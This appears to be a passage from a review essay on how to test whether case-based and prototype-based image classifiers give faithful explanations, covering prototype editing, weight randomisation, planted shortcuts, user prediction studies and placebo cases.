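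A model that really computes a vote will pass this test almost automatically. The test can still expose faults in the code or the display, such as a list that ranks prototypes by closeness and ignores their weights. But it doesn't show why G was close to the new scan. To find that out, the tester has to change the scan, for example by smoothing the tumour's outline, and see whether G's weight falls.

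Covering part of a photograph may not remove everything that a prototype matches. In Nauta and Seifert's example, a prototype for a car tyre still finds a match if the tester covers one tyre and leaves three visible. The tester must therefore cover every patch that matches well. Even then, the covered photograph may look unlike anything in the training set, and the shape of the cover may reveal what was under it.

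### What editing prototypes has shown

Several groups have let people delete or alter prototypes, mainly to repair faulty models. The edits also provide some evidence about how much the prototypes matter.

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) presents ProtoPDebug, in which a person looks at each prototype alongside the training images that match it best and marks any patches that show something irrelevant. The network then trains further with a penalty on prototypes that resemble the marked patches. In one experiment, coloured squares in the training photographs identified three of the five bird species. After one correction for each square, the network did about as well on test photographs without squares as a network trained without them.

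Bontempelli and colleagues ran a harder experiment on chest X-rays, in which text and other traces of how a hospital took the image can reveal whether the patient has COVID-19. They tested the network on X-rays from different collections, and its F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over the course of the corrections. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the network's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. On five bird species with distracting backgrounds, the average score rose from 0.56 to 0.62.

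These gains suggest that the faults people saw in the prototypes were related to the model's errors. They don't show how much each prototype contributed, because the further training also changed the feature extractor. That training also let new faults appear. For example, after a person rejected tree branches as evidence for one species, the network started to use a chain.

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, describe a cleaner edit that changes only the final weights, not the feature extractor or the prototypes. Many sets of final weights fit the training data almost equally well, and their system, Proto-RSet, approximates these sets as an ellipsoid around the best one. When someone deletes a prototype, the system searches the ellipsoid for a set of weights in which that prototype's weight is zero. If there is none, it reports that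 the model needs the prototype to fit the data about as well.

In one example, deleting a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different. Steady accuracy after a deletion is therefore poor evidence that the deleted prototype was unimportant, since other prototypes may have compensated for its loss.

Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species. They then asked people recruited online to delete every prototype that focused entirely on a square. The researchers judged that 27 of the network's 1,509 prototypes clearly did so. The 31 participants whose work they accepted deleted an average of 80.8 prototypes. The table shows how accuracy changed on photographs without squares.

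| What happened after the deletion | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The other weights stayed the same | −6.4 points |
| The final weights were retrained | −0.6 points |
| Proto-RSet chose new final weights | −0.5 points |
| ProtoPDebug retrained the network | +0.8 points |

ProtoPDebug's results varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points. The first row comes closest to the voting test because nothing compensated for the missing prototypes. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points even though these photographs contained no squares. Either people had deleted some useful prototypes, or the prototypes that seemed to show squares also added to the scores for ordinary birds. In the second case, the pictures showed only part of what those prototypes did.

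Participants knew they were looking for squares, and Donnelly and colleagues rejected the work of 20 others who found too few faulty prototypes or deleted too many sound ones. The study therefore shows that many people can find a visible fault once someone has described it. Accuracy on clean photographs can't show whether squares still affect the edited model. A tester would have to add squares to test photographs and count how many predictions change, much as Gautam and colleagues tested their network on stop signs with and without the yellow square.

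In a small experiment on skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues judged 10 of a model's 21 prototypes to be duplicates or to lie outside the lesion. Deleting nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet indicated that the tenth could not be removed, and when the researchers deleted it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The model evidently relied heavily on a prototype that looked irrelevant. The prototype's picture may have shown the wrong place, or the network may have been using something outside the lesion, and a doctor would need to know which.

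YoursProtoP, the method in *Personalized Interpretability*, splits prototypes instead of deleting them. In June 2025, *Personalized Interpretability* reported a study of 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets. Participants looked at ten PIP-Net prototypes that seemed to mix two things, such as a bird's head and wing, and sorted each one's patches into two groups. The network then learned a separate prototype from each group. Participants rated 88.3% of the split prototypes for birds, 84.2% for cars and 80.4% for pets as more consistent than before. When software chose the groups, purity on birds rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and accuracy stayed at 84.3%.

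People can evidently help make prototypes tidier, but the classifier's output could still depend on the same factors that the pictures don't show. The study did not measure whether deleting one half of a split prototype changes the output as its score implies.

### Randomising the network

If an explanation reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that knowledge. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down, and making a new heat map for the same photograph. GradCAM's maps changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, another popular method, stayed nearly the same even when the network could no longer recognise anything. The Guided Backpropagation maps resembled the output of an edge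 detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model.

In another version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If an explanation looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one, it can't reflect the relation between pictures and labels. They also warn against judging the maps by eye, because with some methods a bird's outline was still visible even though the map's values had changed completely.

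Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, applied the test to cases retrieved after a prediction. They ranked all the training examples by similarity to an input, once with the trained network and once with a random one, and checked whether the rankings matched. They also counted how often the top-ranked case belonged to the class the network had predicted. The table gives five of the 14 measures they compared. A gradient here lists how the network's error on an example would change with each weight. An influence function uses gradients to estimate how a training example affected a prediction.

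| Measure of similarity | Ranking changes with random weights? | Top case belongs to predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | No | 61.5% |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Yes | 88.0% |
| Distance over all hidden layers | No | 84.8% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37.2% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Yes | 99.6% |

Distance over all hidden layers is the most misleading of these methods. It usually finds a case from the right class, so the display looks sensible. But its ranking depends little on what the network has learned, probably because even an untrained network gives similar inputs similar vectors. Influence functions do depend on the trained model, but most of their top cases come from another class and would puzzle a viewer.

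The same test would suit a prototype network. A tester could randomise the feature extractor, project the prototypes onto training patches again, and check whether the pictures still look like a reasonable explanation. This is worth trying because García-Cuesta and colleagues' random prototypes decoded into sharp digits. The test can also be run on models with built-in explanations. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of one such image classifier, which does not use cases, and the classifier's heat maps changed considerably.

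Passing a test that randomises a model's weights is weak evidence of transparency. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may simply make gradients noisier, so a saliency map could change even if it was never informative. A tumour classifier that relied entirely on scanner brightness would also pass, because its nearest cases would change once its weights were random.

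### Planting a shortcut and telling nobody

Solving the brightness problem requires a model with a fault that the tester knows about and the viewer doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on images in which a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background indicated one class. They then confirmed that each network used its shortcut by adding it to images from other classes. Without this check, an explanation that omitted the tag could be accurate, because the network might not have used the tag. A network counted as faulty if it assigned more than 85% of the altered images to the class associated with the shortcut, and as sound if that figure stayed below 10% for every shortcut.

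If cases reveal a model's reasons, seeing them should make people suspicious of the faulty model but not the sound one. Cases that merely look appropriate would make both models seem equally good. In the study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale of 1 to 5. About half had trained a model before, and only some knew there might be a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings.

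| Shown with the predictions | Not told, sound model | Not told, faulty model | Told, sound model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Training cases ranked by influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Training cases lowered uninformed people's rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, but they lowered the sound model's rating by the same amount. If the study had included only faulty models, the drop would have looked like success. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led uninformed people to reject a faulty model, and that only the named concepts led informed people to do so.

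The cases did contain some useful information. For images with the shortcut, more of the faulty model's top-ranked training cases also contained it. But someone has to suspect the hospital tag before choosing tagged images to inspect. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post hoc explanations may reveal shortcuts that nobody knows about.

Adebayo and colleagues tested retrieved cases. Prototypes might do better because they display what the network has stored, and in the bird experiments, at least, some prototypes plainly showed coloured squares. The same experiment still needs to be run with people who expect nothing unusual. It should also include shortcuts that are hard to see, because squares are easy to spot and a display that shows them could still miss blurring, compression or a bright scanner.

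### Asking people to predict mistakes

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed forward simulation, a test in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. How informative the test is depends on which inputs are chosen. If a model names 90% of birds correctly, an expert who ignores the explanation and names every bird correctly will predict 90% of the model's outputs, but none of its mistakes. At least half of the test inputs should therefore be ones the model gets wrong, and predictions on these should be scored separately.

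Retrieved cases can reveal a model's output without showing how the model reached it. People who see three Caspian terns will predict "Caspian tern", whether or not the model used those cases. A test can avoid this by asking people to predict how the model will respond to altered inputs. Suppose a network classifies tumours by brightness but displays cases with ragged outlines. People who believed the display would expect the classification to change if the outline were smoothed, but not if the scan were dimmed. Both predictions would be wrong, whereas a display showing that the network relied on brightness could have helped them predict both results correctly.

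A related test checks whether people can see what a prototype stands for. Participants see several patches that match the same prototype and one that doesn't, and try to pick out the intruder. Nauta and Seifert report that people answered 97% to 99% correctly in an earlier study of concepts learned by a network. They suspect the task was too easy and suggest using an intruder that slightly matches the prototype. It would also help to include weaker true matches, since users will see those in practice.

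People who accurately predict a model's outputs on altered inputs have learned something about how it behaves, but only for the kinds of change in the test. A participant who has learned to predict the effect of dimming an image may not know how adding a hospital tag would change the output.

### Random cases as a placebo

Randomly chosen cases of the predicted class can serve as a placebo, to measure how much of the benefit comes from seeing any cases at all. One group sees the cases the model used, and another sees random ones in the same layout, with the same kind of boxes and captions. A third group that sees only the label is still necessary, because both kinds of case might do harm.

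Suppose one group of people sees the model's own cases for a Caspian tern, a second group sees random photographs of Caspian terns, and both try to predict the model's outputs and catch its errors. The first group should do better if the model's cases help people understand its decision, but the groups should do about equally well if people benefit only from seeing what the bird looks like. Even a better result for the first group wouldn't show that the cases are faithful, because a separate program could also find close resemblances that teach people more about terns than random photographs do.

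Das and colleagues' random sentences came close to this design, as did the random photographs that Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen showed every participant and the example photographs in HIVE. The HIVE photographs, however, accompanied predictions from networks other than ProtoPNet.

A computer can run a rough version of this test without participants. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) uses Hanawa and colleagues' check that the top case comes from the predicted class, and notes that a case chosen at random from *C* equally common classes would pass 1/*C* of the time, or 10% with ten classes. But a placebo drawn from the predicted class would always pass, so this check can't distinguish it from a real explanation.

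Hanawa and colleagues used a stricter check of whether the cases a method picks are more specific to the input than random cases from the right class. They randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained a network to tell those two apart, and checked whether the training case ranked most similar to the input came from the same original class. If ten equally common classes form two groups of five, a random case from the right group passes only 20% of the time. Cases chosen by the cosine similarity of gradients passed 75.3% of the time on average across the experiments, and those chosen by distance in the last hidden layer passed 63.1%. Both methods picked cases that were clearly more specific than random ones, even though the networks had not been trained to separate the original classes.

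### The neighbours of an ordinary network

The last comparison tests whether people benefit when the cases are part of the computation. A researcher trains an ordinary network to the same accuracy as the case-based one, uses it to find the training cases nearest each input, and shows people both networks' cases in the same layout. If built-in comparison makes a model easier to understand, people should predict the case-based network's outputs more accurately than the ordinary network's and catch more of its errors.

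Two networks can be equally accurate and still make quite different mistakes, so matching their accuracy isn't enough to make the comparison fair. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen had this problem when they compared their voting classifiers with ResNet-50. The researcher could restrict the test to images on which both networks give the same answer. A cleaner design would show every participant the same predictions from one voting network. Half would see the cases that received the most weight in the vote, and the others would see neighbours from the ordinary network. Any difference between the groups would then come from the choice of cases.

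If the two groups did equally well, built-in comparison would have no demonstrated benefit for these users. It could still matter to an auditor who has to establish which records a decision used, because retrieved neighbours don't provide that information. If the group shown the network's own cases did better, it might be because those cases resembled the input more closely. The test with altered inputs would still be needed to check whether people understood the resemblance correctly.

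### Which tests have researchers run?

The table lists the experiments that applied each of these tests to each kind of model. A dash means that none of the studies discussed above ran the test, though other studies may have. Guarantees that a list of scores is sufficient are separate because they rest on proofs instead of experiments.

| Kind of model | Changing the cases | Random weights | Planted shortcut | People predict outputs | Random cases as placebo | Ordinary network's neighbours |
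|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-prototype networks | Gautam and colleagues; Bontempelli and colleagues; Donnelly and colleagues | – | The same three studies, but not with uninformed viewers | Kim and colleagues; Davoodi and colleagues; Pardyl and colleagues (location of matches only) | Partly: Kim and colleagues | – |
| Prototype models for text or tables | Earlier evaluation of Proto-lm, as Koulogeorge and colleagues report | – | – | Hase and Bansal | Das and colleagues, with random sentences | – |
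| Networks in which labelled cases vote | Wang and Sabuncu | – | – | – | – | Only the ordinary network's label: Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen |
| Ordinary networks with retrieved cases | Cannot change the output without retraining | Hanawa and colleagues | Adebayo and colleagues (2022), with uninformed viewers | – | Partly: Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen | Does not apply |
| Language models given labelled examples | Min and colleagues; Wei and colleagues | – | In the input, not the training data: Turpin and colleagues; Balasubramanian and colleagues | – | – | – |
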